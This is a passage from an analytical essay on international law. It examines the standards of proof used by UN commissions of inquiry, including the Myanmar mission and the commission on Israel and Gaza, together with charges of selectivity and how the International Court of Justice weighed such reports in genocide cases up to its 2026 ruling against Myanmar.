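The al-Bashir judgment governs arrest warrants and does not bind UN missions. But the Myanmar mission used almost the same standard, asking whether a prudent person could "reasonably conclude" that something had happened, so it did not need to rule out expulsion as an explanation to recommend prosecution. By calling every alternative unreasonable, it claimed to have met something close to the trial test. Its treatment of expulsion does not support that claim. No defence lawyer had challenged its evidence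 either, and an explanation that looks unreasonable on such evidence may look better after a trial. The commission that found genocide in Gaza in 2025 mixed the two tests in a similar way.

### Does this make genocide too easy to allege?

Critics of the lower test worry that it would justify accusations of genocide in many wars. Persecution, hateful speeches and massacres of one ethnic group are common in war, and an intent to destroy that group will often be one reasonable explanation among several. If inquiries make the accusation often and courts then reject it, governments may take later warnings less seriously.

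Defenders of the lower standard reply that a mission should not have to meet a trial court's standard of proof. As in other inquiries, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would reward a government for keeping its records secret. Waiting for such proof would also defeat one purpose of the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it, because there may be nobody left to protect by the time a trial ends. Judges order arrests on reasonable grounds, so it would be odd to forbid a mission to recommend an investigation on the same basis.

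This reply justifies the Myanmar mission's formal conclusion in 2018, because the mission asked for prosecutions and left guilt to a court, and its evidence was easily strong enough for that. The reply does not justify announcing that a state has committed genocide when expulsion is just as plausible an explanation. A mission can avoid overstating its case by naming the best rival explanation and saying whether it has ruled that explanation out or only thinks it less likely. The Myanmar mission discussed rival explanations openly, so readers can see where its argument is weakest, but it dismissed expulsion with more confidence than its evidence allowed.

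## Israel and the Palestinian territory since 2021, and the charge of selectivity

The Myanmar mission recommended prosecutions for genocide and left the question of guilt to a court. The UN commission on Israel and the Palestinian territory went further in September 2025, when it concluded that the state of Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and was still committing it. It repeated the conclusion in October 2026, when two of its three members were new. Israel rejects the findings and argues that the Human Rights Council singles it out, a complaint other governments under investigation have made.

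### A commission with no end date

The Council created the commission on 27 May 2021, days after an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas. Twenty-four states voted in favour, 9 against and 14 abstained. The commissioners must investigate all alleged violations in Israel and the occupied territory leading up to and since 13 April 2021. According to Clarion India's *Justice Muralidhar to Head UN Inquiry Into Israel’s Violations*, their mandate also covers the "root causes" of the conflict, including systemic discrimination based on national, ethnic, racial or religious identity. In 2024 the Council asked them for further reports on Israeli settlers and on arms transfers, including weapons that Israel used in Gaza.

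The Syria commission is older, but the Council has to keep voting to renew it. The commission on Israel continues unless a majority votes to close it.

The commission's first chair was Navi Pillay, a South African judge and former High Commissioner for Human Rights. She served with Miloon Kothari, an Indian housing expert, and Chris Sidoti, a former member of the Myanmar mission. All three resigned in 2025, and Pillay gave her last report to the General Assembly that October, according to Global Issues' *Israel responsible for four genocidal acts in Gaza* (2025). The Council's president reappointed Sidoti and chose two new members. Brut's *Inside the Findings of the UN Report on Israel-Palestine Conflict* (2026) identifies them as Srinivasan Muralidhar, the new chair and a former chief justice of an Indian high court, and Florence Mumba, a Zambian jurist who had served on international criminal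 tribunals.

Israel announced in February 2022 that it would not cooperate with the commission, and it has kept the commission out of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In 2024 the commission complained that Israel was obstructing its contact with victims of the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, so the refusal also limited what the commission could learn about crimes against Israelis.

### The finding of genocide

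The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) covers the period from the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died, to 31 July 2025. The commissioners drew mainly on their own earlier reports. They found that Israeli forces had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious harm, imposing deadly living conditions and taking measures to prevent births. They had no evidence of the fifth act, transferring children out of the group.

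The evidence of mass killing was very strong. The commission used a death toll of 60,199, including 18,430 children. The toll does not separate fighters from civilians, but killing members of either group can be an act of genocide if the killers intend to destroy the protected group they belong to. The distinction matters more for establishing that intent, because an army also kills fighters in an ordinary war.

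The finding on births was weaker and depended heavily on one attack. A tank shell hit the Al-Basma clinic, Gaza's main fertility centre, and blew up five liquid nitrogen tanks preserving about 5,000 reproductive specimens. The clinic was a separate building and suffered more damage than those around it, and the commission found no credible sign of military use. It concluded that Israeli forces knew what the building was and meant to destroy its contents. These facts suggest that the tank crew aimed at the building, but not that it knew what was inside. The Goldstone mission left the same gap when it inferred what an officer knew about the al-Samouni house. An Israeli army spokesperson said the army was unaware of the strike and did not deliberately target fertility clinics.

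To assess intent, the commission relied on the pattern of Israel's conduct and on officials' statements, which it treated as direct evidence. On 9 October 2023 the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a complete siege of Gaza and said Israel was fighting "human animals". The next day he told soldiers, "We will eliminate everything." President Isaac Herzog said that "an entire nation" was responsible for the attack. Prime Minister Netanyahu invoked Amalek, a people in the Bible whom God orders the Israelites to kill, including the infants.

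These statements need more interpretation than the magazine in which ISIS explained its treatment of the Yazidis. Gallant said "There will be no Hamas" just before "We will eliminate everything", and in that speech he called Hamas fighters "human animals". Herzog later said that many Palestinians were innocent. The commission dismissed this as an attempt to deflect responsibility, but it is unfair to count a speaker's harshest remark against him and give no weight to his correction. The siege is harder to explain away, because Gallant was announcing a policy that would cut off supplies to more than two million people, most of whom were plainly not fighters.

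The pattern of conduct included the siege, the destruction of hospitals and the shooting of children. The commission cited a *New York Times* poll in which 44 of 53 health workers reported seeing several preteen children who had been shot in the head or chest. It argued that shooting children does nothing to defeat Hamas or free hostages, so these could not have been the only aims. The respondents were not a random sample, and the wounds do not show who fired. But it is difficult to blame stray bullets when so many health workers reported the same injuries.

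Expulsion is again the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Israeli officials called for Palestinians to leave for other countries, and the commission described an ideology "requiring the removal" of Palestinians from their land. But most people in Gaza had no way out, and the commission found that Israel had denied exit visas to patients in great medical need. Besieging people is stronger evidence of an intent to destroy them if they cannot leave. However, the siege could also have been an attempt to make life unbearable until Hamas surrendered or another country opened its border, which might be a grave crime without being genocide.

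### Conflicting standards

The commission described its level of certainty differently in different parts of the paper:

| Part of the paper | Standard or test |
|---|---|
| Introduction | "Reasonable grounds to conclude" |
| Law on inferring intent | Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference |
| Conclusion of the chapter on intent | "Fully conclusive evidence" for the statements; only reasonable inference for the conduct |
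| Responsibility of Israel's leaders | "Reasonable grounds" to conclude that they had the intent |

A commission that needs only reasonable grounds does not have to meet the International Court of Justice's standard of "fully conclusive evidence". Under the al-Bashir appeal judgment, it also does not have to show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference. The evidence from Gaza easily supports the more modest conclusion that genocidal intent was a reasonable inference. The commission claimed much more certainty than that, although it had not seen Israel's military orders or heard from its officers, and nobody had cross-examined its witnesses on Israel's behalf.

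A sympathetic reader could say that the commission first found reasonable grounds to believe each fact, and then asked which inference those facts allowed. That would reconcile the standards, but the conclusion can be no firmer than the facts it rests on. If an inference needs five independent facts, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. The commission's inference did not need every fact to be true, because many incidents supported the same pattern. But calling the evidence "fully conclusive" hides any uncertainty about those incidents.

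The paper is also inconsistent about individuals. The commission wrote that it was examining state responsibility, not individual criminal responsibility, yet it concluded that Herzog, Netanyahu and Gallant had incited genocide. It acknowledged that incitement is a crime that individuals commit. It also named the men publicly, whereas most commissions would have put their names on a sealed list.

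### The October 2026 report

A ceasefire began in Gaza in October 2025. In a report published on 26 October 2026, the commission, now under Muralidhar, concluded that Israel had continued to commit genocidal acts with intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza. According to Geo News' *Israel rejects UN commission's findings on Gaza genocide as 'misinformation campaign'* (2026), the commission cited artillery, drone and sniper fire in crowded areas and described how the "Yellow Line", supposedly a temporary ceasefire boundary, was moving deeper into Gaza. The commission said the share of Gaza under Israeli military control had risen from about 53 to 60 per cent.

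Killing slowed sharply after the ceasefire, which makes a continuing intent to destroy harder to infer from deaths alone. According to deHahn (2026), in *Israel 'continues to commit genocidal acts' in Gaza, UN commission says*, the commission also found that much of the killing and harm was "a direct result of Israel’s expansion of territorial control". Evidence that a government wants land does not by itself show that it intends to destroy the people living there, though it can intend both.

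Much of the report concerned the West Bank, where the commission found that Israeli forces had committed crimes against humanity, including extermination, torture, rape and persecution. Israeli air strikes killed six Palestinians there between 2008 and 6 October 2023, and 254 in the three years that followed. The increase shows a drastic change in Israel's methods, but not how many of the dead were civilians. The commission also reported that 34,176 people remained displaced in August 2026. Muralidhar described a strategy to exterminate and displace Palestinians. The figures are stronger evidence of displacement than of extermination, which requires killing on a large scale.

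### The response to the findings

Israel's ambassador in Geneva, Daniel Meron, accused the commission of trying to undermine Israel's legitimacy and deny its right to exist. NEWSru.co.il's *МИД Израиля обвинил ООН в оправдании джихадистского терроризма* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the October report a propaganda document from a politicised Council. Other Israeli officials wanted the commission dismantled, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel Rejects Gaza “Genocide” Report, Calls for Inquiry Commission to Be Dismantled* (2026). According to the same article, the Associated Press could not independently verify testimony in the report, including accounts of assaults on female detainees.

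These statements attack the commission more than its evidence. Israel's substantive defence is that it was fighting Hamas, which operates among civilians, and that it let in aid and told people to evacuate. Evacuation warnings are evidence against an intent to kill everyone in an area, but they count for less if soldiers also attacked the evacuation routes and designated safe areas, as the commission found.

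UN Watch, a Geneva group that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias at the UN, argued in its *Legal Analysis of the Pillay Commission's September 2025 Report* (2025) that another of the commission's reports had "no legal authority". That is correct in the sense that no commission's findings are binding, but it does not show that the report was inaccurate. The group also called the genocide allegation "thoroughly refuted", but did not discuss it in that analysis.

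Defenders of the commission point out that others agree with it. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, and the Israeli group B'Tselem did so in July 2025. B'Tselem's agreement is notable because the group is hard to accuse of hostility to Israelis. But the commission and both groups relied on many of the same public statements, casualty figures and incidents, so their findings provide less independent support than three investigations normally would. In a debate summarised by the UN, a speaker for a UN committee praised the commission for rigorously examining evidence and recognising crimes by all parties.

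Governments could take the commission's evidence seriously without adopting its finding of genocide. In *United Nations Third Committee*, Daley Whitworth (2025), speaking for Australia, said the details of the commission's report were of "serious concern", but she based her demand to Israel on the International Court of Justice's binding interim orders, not on the genocide finding.

### Which governments the Council investigates

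Complaints about selectivity usually combine four claims: the Council chooses situations for political reasons, its mandates prejudge the result, the commissioners are biased, and the findings are therefore false. The first is the easiest to prove.

Since 2007 the Council has had a standing agenda item on the Palestinian and other occupied Arab territories, the only situation with its own item. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, criticised the decision soon afterwards. Nine of the Council's first 30 special sessions concerned Israel's conduct, compared with five on Syria. The Council has also created eight inquiries into Israel's conduct: on the 2006 Lebanon war, a shelling at Beit Hanoun the same year, the Gaza wars of 2008–09 and 2014, the aid flotilla, settlements, the 2018 protests, and the whole conflict since 2021. Supporters of this attention reply that Israel has occupied the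 territory since 1967 and that the UN has a special responsibility for it. These reasons justify keeping the subject on the agenda, but not neglecting other countries.

Other governments have escaped scrutiny through votes in the Human Rights Council. On 7 October 2021 the Council voted by 21 to 18, with 7 abstentions, against renewing its group of experts on Yemen. The group had found that all sides in the war might have committed war crimes, including the Saudi-led coalition. Saudi Arabia was not a member of the Council but lobbied against the group. The draft resolution was the first to fail in the Council's 15 years, and its defeat ended the inquiry while the war continued.

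A year later, on 6 October 2022, the Council rejected a proposal to debate China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. OHCHR had found that this treatment might amount to crimes against humanity. The proposal would not have created an inquiry.

Political influence does not fully explain which countries UN bodies investigate. In March 2022 the Council voted 32 to 2 to set up an inquiry into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *The Politics of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten, 2006) analysed which countries the Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, targeted between 1977 and 2001. It found that after the Cold War the Commission's choices depended less on power and alliances and more on countries' actual abuses and commitments. The data end before the Council existed, but the study is evidence that UN bodies take the facts into account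 when choosing their targets.

Funding shortages now affect the selection too. In February 2025 the Council ordered a commission on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it could not start for months because the UN lacked funds. The General Assembly then cut the UN's regular budget from $3.72 billion for 2025 to $3.45 billion for 2026. Shortages also hurt existing inquiries, such as the Syria commission, which lost half its staff. But an inquiry that already has investigators and files can continue on a smaller scale, while one that has not started produces nothing. Cuts therefore tend to favour situations the Council chose years ago.

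### Mandates and their results

The charge that the mandate prejudges the result was stronger against the Council's original resolution for the Goldstone mission, which concerned Israel's violations. The 2021 mandate covers both Israel and the occupied territory and exempts no party, but parts of it lean one way. The request to examine systemic discrimination as a root cause suggests that the Council expected the commission to find some, and the 2024 requests about settlers and arms transfers were directed mainly at Israel's conduct. However, the Council also condemned Assad's government in the resolution that created the Syria commission, and few people now think this made the commission's findings about his prisons wrong.

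The commission has used its freedom to investigate Palestinians. It published a separate paper on the attacks of 7 October and called them "brutal war crimes". Its *Report of the Commission of Inquiry*, presented in June 2026, dealt with killings and harm by non-state actors, including Israeli settlers and Hamas. In October 2026 the commission accused the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, of targeting dissenters.

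Rovner (2026), in *Legal Analysis of the Pillay Commission's June 2026 Report*, saw a "persistent bias" in the June report. The commission's speech to the Council on 15 June, published by the UN (2026), gave critics some support. It opened with "the most devastating attack against the Palestinian people since 1948" and recalled the genocide finding, although the new report was about settlers and armed groups. The opening shows the commission's emphasis, but it does not show that the findings about either group were wrong. The commission's record disproves the claim that it ignores Palestinian crimes, but does not settle whether it applies the same scepticism to both sides.

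### Commissioners with past opinions

Bias in a commissioner is a more serious problem, because commissioners decide which witnesses to believe and which inferences to draw. In August 2014 the Council's president appointed William Schabas, a Canadian law professor, to chair the inquiry into that summer's Gaza war. Israel complained that the Palestine Liberation Organization had paid him $1,300 in 2012 for a legal opinion. Schabas denied that this had influenced him, but he resigned on 2 February 2015 so that the dispute would not overshadow the report.

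His resignation was right even if he was impartial. A judge who had been paid to advise one party would not normally hear a case about that party's war, and the size of the fee would hardly matter. The Council could have avoided the problem by vetting him thoroughly before appointing him. Mary McGowan Davis, who had led the follow-up to the Goldstone report, took over as chair. In June 2015 the commission reported possible war crimes by both Israel and Palestinian armed groups. Israel rejected that report as well, despite the change of chair.

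Kothari gave critics of the current commission better evidence. In a 2022 interview he said that "the Jewish lobby" largely controlled social media, and he questioned why Israel was a member of the UN. He apologised for the remark about the lobby but stayed on the commission until 2025, and so took part in the finding of genocide. Someone who doubts that a state belongs in the UN should not decide whether it has committed genocide.

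The members who replaced Pillay and Kothari repeated and extended the genocide finding, which is some evidence that it did not come from those two people's prejudices. But this evidence is limited, because Sidoti remained and the new members inherited the old files and a published position that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

### What selectivity does to a finding

Selective investigation is unfair to those investigated and to victims elsewhere, but it does not make the findings false. The Council's refusal to debate Xinjiang, for example, has no bearing on who shot a child in Gaza.

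Bias among the investigators is different, because it changes how likely they are to make a false finding. Suppose a reader starts out thinking an accusation is 50 per cent likely to be true. If a fair commission would make the finding 80 per cent of the time when the accusation is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, its finding raises the probability to about 89 per cent. If a biased commission would make the finding 95 per cent of the time when the accusation is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, its finding raises the probability only to about 61 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate how bias makes a finding less informative without making it false. Readers can rely less on the commissioners' judgment when they can check the evidence themselves, as they can with a minister's recorded speech but not with a confidential interview.

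Because situations are chosen selectively, states cannot be ranked by counting UN findings. A country can have few findings simply because few investigators looked. There have been eight inquiries on Israel and none by the Council on Xinjiang, but that difference does not show which government has behaved worse.

Selectivity also gives governments a reason, or an excuse, to refuse cooperation. In early 2024 Israel admitted Pramila Patten, the UN's special representative on sexual violence in conflict, who does not work for the Council. She reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that sexual violence, including rape, had occurred during the 7 October attack, and Israel cited her conclusion widely. Israel was therefore willing to accept a UN finding at this standard from someone it trusted, when it expected the finding to support its case. A fairer Council might not have persuaded Israel to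 admit investigators examining its own army, but it would have made the refusal harder to defend.

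## What weight the International Court of Justice gives to commission reports

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states through binding judgments. It has few rules for excluding evidence, so a government can submit almost anything, and the parties argue mainly about evidential weight, meaning how much a piece of evidence should count towards the Court's conclusion. Like other readers of a commission's report, the judges must decide how far to rely on findings that somebody else made, from evidence the judges may not see in full.

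In a genocide case, the evidence must be "fully conclusive" and the judges "fully convinced". Reasonable grounds to believe is a far lower standard. Yet in November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, in a case that depended heavily on UN investigators' work. The Court had worked out how to treat such material in three earlier cases.

### Congo v. Uganda, 2005

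Uganda's army fought in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 to 2003, and Congo accused Uganda of aggression, atrocities and plunder. The evidence included reports by UN officials, peacekeepers and experts, and the findings of a judicial inquiry that Uganda itself had set up under Judge David Porter.

The Court said it was wary of evidence that a party had prepared specially for the case and of evidence from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid particular attention to admissions that harmed the side making them. Porter's inquiry did well on these tests because experienced judges had cross-examined people who were directly involved. Both governments also accepted the report.

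The evidence in the UN reports had not been tested by cross-examination, but the Court was willing to use the reports to the extent that they had probative value and, where necessary, were corroborated by other credible sources. Several credible reports consistently described Ugandan troops killing and torturing civilians, and the Court considered this enough to establish massive violations without ruling on each incident. It refused to rely on some other documents because they were uncorroborated, second-hand or partisan.

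The Court found that Ugandan officers and soldiers had looted gold, diamonds and other resources, but that it had no credible evidence of a government policy of looting. This wording leaves open whether there was such a policy, unlike the Darfur commission's conclusion on genocide.

### Bosnia v. Serbia, 2007

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide there and elsewhere in the country. *The Fall of Srebrenica*, a 1999 report by the UN Secretary-General to the General Assembly, was among the documents before the Court.

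The Court asked three questions about reports of this kind:

1. Is the source partisan or neutral?
2. How did its authors produce it? An anonymous press article and the product of a careful, court-like process are at opposite ends of the scale.
3. What is the quality or character of the evidence? Admissions against interest and undisputed facts are worth more.

The Court wrote that *The Fall of Srebrenica* had "considerable authority" because it was carefully prepared, drew on a wide range of sources and had independent authors. The report also carried more weight because the UN was criticising itself for its own peacekeepers' failure to protect the town.

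The Court relied on the Yugoslavia tribunal rather than the report to establish genocidal intent. The tribunal had already tried Bosnian Serb officers for the massacre, and the Court treated the tribunal's findings of fact at trial as highly persuasive. The Court gave hardly any weight to the mere fact that the tribunal's prosecutors had included a charge in an indictment.

The Court looked at who had made a claim and how they had tested it, and an indictment is one side's accusation. If the standard of proof alone determined a document's weight, an indictment should have counted for more than a commission's report. A judge at the tribunal confirmed an indictment only if there was a prima facie case, which is more than the Darfur commission thought it could establish.

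The "fully conclusive" standard that the Court applied in this case comes from a 1949 judgment about British warships that had struck mines off Albania. The Court added that it would infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if the pattern could point to nothing else. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) notes that the evidence met this test only for Srebrenica. The Court held that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide there. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent the killings and to punish those responsible, but did not hold Serbia responsible for the killings themselves.

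### Croatia v. Serbia, 2015

Croatia sued Serbia over the war that followed Croatia's declaration of independence in 1991, and Serbia counterclaimed over a Croatian offensive in 1995. Both states filed reports by official and independent bodies, and the Court assessed the reports using the same three questions.

Croatia's witness statements were more problematic. Police had taken many of them, the circumstances were not always clear, and some were unsigned. The Court gave no weight to statements that the witness had neither signed nor later confirmed. Even a true statement is useless to a court that cannot tell who made it or how it was taken. This is a serious obstacle for evidence collected by commissions, which often have to withhold witnesses' names to protect them.

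The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed Croats, but concluded that the forces had mainly wanted to drive Croats out. It relied heavily on the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose prosecutors had never charged anyone with genocide against the Croats. It restated its test in the form lawyers now use, which requires that genocidal intent be the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the conduct. It dismissed Croatia's claim by 15 votes to 2 and Serbia's unanimously.

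In both Balkan cases, another international court had already heard witnesses and ruled on what particular officers intended. The Rohingya case had no such judgments, which Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described as a "stabilising crutch".

### The 2020 order

The Gambia brought the case against Myanmar on 11 November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to the IIMM's *ICJ*. (The IIMM, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, collects evidence for use in court.) The Gambia also asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the Court decides the case.

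To order provisional measures against Myanmar, the Court needed only to find that the rights The Gambia claimed were plausible and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm, not that genocide had taken place. It relied on the fact-finding mission's reports for both findings. It cited the mission's 2018 conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe that serious crimes had occurred that warranted criminal investigation, including for genocide, and its 2019 warning that the Rohingya were still at serious risk. Myanmar argued that the Court should ask at this stage whether the evidence could support any inference other than genocide, but the Court declined.

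On 23 January 2020 the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, to preserve evidence and to report regularly on the steps it was taking. Findings on reasonable grounds suit this kind of decision because ordering an innocent government not to commit genocide does it little harm, whereas refusing the order could lead to deaths. In 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had violated the requirement to preserve evidence.

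### The argument of January 2026

By the final hearings, held from 12 to 29 January 2026, the mission's standard of proof had become one of the main points in dispute. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that the mission's reports and the statements it had collected did not meet the standard required for the Court to consider them (CNI News, *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards*, 2026). Myanmar's lawyers also called the mission biased (The Financial Express, *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*). Myanmar's agent, the minister Ko Ko Hlaing, called the mission's report a "condemnation without trial" (Impunity Watch, *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*).

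Ko Ko Hlaing's objection had some merit, since nobody had put Myanmar's case to the mission's witnesses. But Myanmar had ignored the mission's questions and draft findings, and the case before the Court now gave it the trial it said was missing. Staker's argument would also count against *The Fall of Srebrenica*, which did not meet a trial standard either. The Court had nevertheless used that report with approval, as The Gambia pointed out.

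Myanmar had a better argument when it asked the judges to assess each report by its source, method and quality, and by whether its authors had access to the places concerned. The Court itself uses the first three criteria. The fourth is fair even though Myanmar itself had refused access, because a lack of access leaves a gap in the evidence, whoever caused it.

The Gambia called the mission's reports authoritative, stressing that its investigators had worked carefully and that other evidence agreed well with the reports. It also relied on reports by human rights organisations. Fortify Rights (2026), one of these organisations, recounts that The Gambia described the group's findings as "consistent and corroborative" with satellite images and survivors' testimony, while Myanmar wanted the judges to treat them as hearsay. Fortify Rights was not a neutral observer, since its head was a member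 of The Gambia's delegation.

The Gambia also gave weight to some other material partly because it matched the mission's findings, and then cited the match as a reason to trust the mission. Such a match adds little when the material came from an organisation that had interviewed the same refugees. Staker made a related point about citations, telling the judges that they should not assume a report cited for a fact "necessarily supports that fact", according to Courthouse News.

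### What the Court did with the mission's findings

On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found that a state had done so.

*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international law professor Marko Milanovic, examines how the judges handled the evidence. They kept the "fully conclusive" standard, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth, one of the majority, had invited her colleagues to rethink it. Milanovic thinks this standard has always been the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt under another name. The judges held that they should rely on the mission's findings with some caution because it had applied a lower standard. But they also found its method rigorous and the mission itself, on the whole, more credible than similar sources the Court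 had used in earlier cases.

These two judgments are compatible because the mission's standard set only the least evidence it would accept before making a finding. The quality of the evidence depended on the mission's method and could be far above that minimum. For example, satellite images of a burned village are as convincing to a judge as to a fact-finder, even if the fact-finder claimed only reasonable grounds.

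The outcome shows the judges doing their own sorting. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, gives enough detail to set some of their conclusions beside the mission's:

| Question | The mission, on reasonable grounds | The Court, if fully convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Did the army kill and seriously harm Rohingya? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it impose conditions of life calculated to destroy them? | Yes | Yes |
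| Did it impose measures intended to prevent births? | Yes | Not conclusively proved |
| Was the army only fighting insurgents? | No | No |
| Was there genocidal intent? | The factors that allow the inference were present | Yes |

The finding on births was one of the mission's weakest. The Court accepted that soldiers had committed rape and treated sexual violence as evidence of genocidal intent, but it did not find the genocidal act concerning births proved. On other points, it accepted facts close to those the mission had reported, including the number of villages destroyed and an estimate of at least 10,000 dead.

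A court can therefore use a commission's findings without adopting the commission's standard of proof. If it can see the evidence behind each finding, it can accept some with more certainty than the commission claimed and reject others. A report that states only its conclusions would be much less useful, however high a standard the commission had applied.

### The evidence that closed the gap

The judges had much more evidence than the mission's reports, most importantly from the investigative mechanism (IIMM). The IIMM says it gave both parties 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports and two records of meetings with military defectors. The analytical reports covered, among other subjects, hate speech on Facebook, the army's Western Regional Command, the destruction of Rohingya land, and the weapons of ARSA, the armed group whose attacks had preceded the operations. The Court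 gave considerable weight to the witness statements and to six of the reports. Milanovic explains that the mechanism had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

This material is more useful to a court than a mission's summary of an interview. A full statement shows what the witness said and how the witness knew it, so lawyers can look for gaps and contradictions. Many of Croatia's police statements had lacked this information. The mechanism still had to black out some details and withhold anything that might endanger a source. It also chose what to share, and although it describes the selection as representative of its wider collection, the parties could not check that.

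Its evidence was also not wholly separate from the mission's. The mission had handed over its files when it closed, and some of the same survivors may have spoken to both.

The hearings allowed counsel to question the other side's witnesses, which the mission could not offer. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. Three eyewitnesses who had lived in villages where the operations took place testified in closed session. The hearings concentrated on Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, according to the IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026). In its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ examined the events in these three villages in detail and then turned to seven other places. Five witnesses and experts are few for events on this scale, but the judges could check part of the written evidence against their live testimony.

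Some of the evidence came from Myanmar's side. The judges looked at statements about the Rohingya by the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and others in the army, and at a network of Facebook pages connected with the military. Statements like these avoid the main weakness of refugee testimony because they did not come from the army's opponents. Their meaning can still be disputed, as the argument over the commander's "unfinished job" shows.

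### The only inference, but not the only intent

All this made it very hard to deny that the atrocities had happened. The judges then had to decide what the army was trying to achieve. They examined four kinds of evidence about intent:

- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the Rohingya
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, which the army burned and razed while the authorities settled other people on the land
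- acts that struck at the foundations of the group, namely sexual violence and attacks on children
- the systematic nature and the scale of the violence

Much of this overlaps with the mission's five indicators and has the same limitation, since most of it would also fit a campaign of expulsion. The Court's interest in context was partly new. As Theilen (2026) points out in *Kontext Als Absicht*, the Court had seen no need in the Croatian case to go into the "political and historical origins" of the events. Decades of persecution do help to explain a massacre, but the motive for such persecution can also be to make a minority leave.

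The judges next asked whether any other explanation was reasonable. They rejected Myanmar's claim that it had been fighting terrorists. They accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

Expulsion was harder, and the Court clarified its test in addressing it. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it can exist alongside other intents. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, reports that all the judges agreed on this distinction. An army can intend both to destroy part of a people and to drive out the rest. At Srebrenica, for example, Bosnian Serb forces killed the men and boys and bused most of the women and children out of the area. The expulsion did not prevent a finding of genocide.

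Evidence that Myanmar's generals wanted to drive out the Rohingya therefore does not rule out genocidal intent. The Court had to exclude the explanation that the generals wanted only to drive them out. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports a rival explanation, and then whether that explanation rules out genocidal intent.

By the end the majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

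### Six judges who were not convinced

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment of all Rohingya for ARSA's attacks were each a reasonable explanation of the violence, so genocidal intent could not be the only one.

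Myanmar appointed Kress as a judge *ad hoc* for this case, as a state may do when it has no judge of its own nationality on the Court. The Gambia appointed Navi Pillay, who later chaired the UN commission on Israel. Each voted for the state that had appointed them, while the permanent judges divided eight to five.

The dissenters thought the UN bodies' evidence fell short even if all of it was true, according to Milanovic's first reading of the opinions in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Their main objection was therefore not to the mission's standard of proof, and proving each killing beyond reasonable doubt would not have persuaded them.

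A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can be. Suppose a judge is certain about what happened in every village, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the army meant to destroy the Rohingya or only to expel or punish them. Suppose too that atrocities like these are twice as likely if the army meant to destroy them as if it did not. The odds that it meant to destroy them are then 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. To reach 98 per cent, the evidence would have to be 49 times as likely, rather than twice. More survivors describing the same kind of attack would not make the judge surer of the army's aim, because an army that meant only to expel the Rohingya might have attacked in the same way. The judge would need evidence that distinguishes the two aims, such as an order, or soldiers killing people who were already leaving.

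The majority did examine attacks on fleeing Rohingya, which are the best evidence of that kind. More than 700,000 people reached Bangladesh, about 70 times the estimated 10,000 dead. This gives the dissenters some support, because an army that wanted to destroy a population would not normally let most of it escape. But the Genocide Convention does not require the attempt to succeed, and at Min Gyi soldiers killed villagers they had trapped against a river.

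The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about what displacement shows. The majority listed it among the circumstances that pointed to genocidal intent, while the dissenters took it as evidence that the aim was expulsion instead. The dissenters have the stronger argument here, because displacement is weak evidence of an intent to destroy unless something else shows that expulsion was not the whole aim. Careful judges could differ on whether the killings of trapped and fleeing people show this.

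In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) take up the dissenters' concern, arguing that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection. Milanovic is more favourable to the majority. In the first part of his longer analysis for EJIL: Talk!, he concludes that the Court kept its standard of proof and its test for inferring intent, but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He sees some truth in the charge that the Court followed its precedents mainly in form, but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

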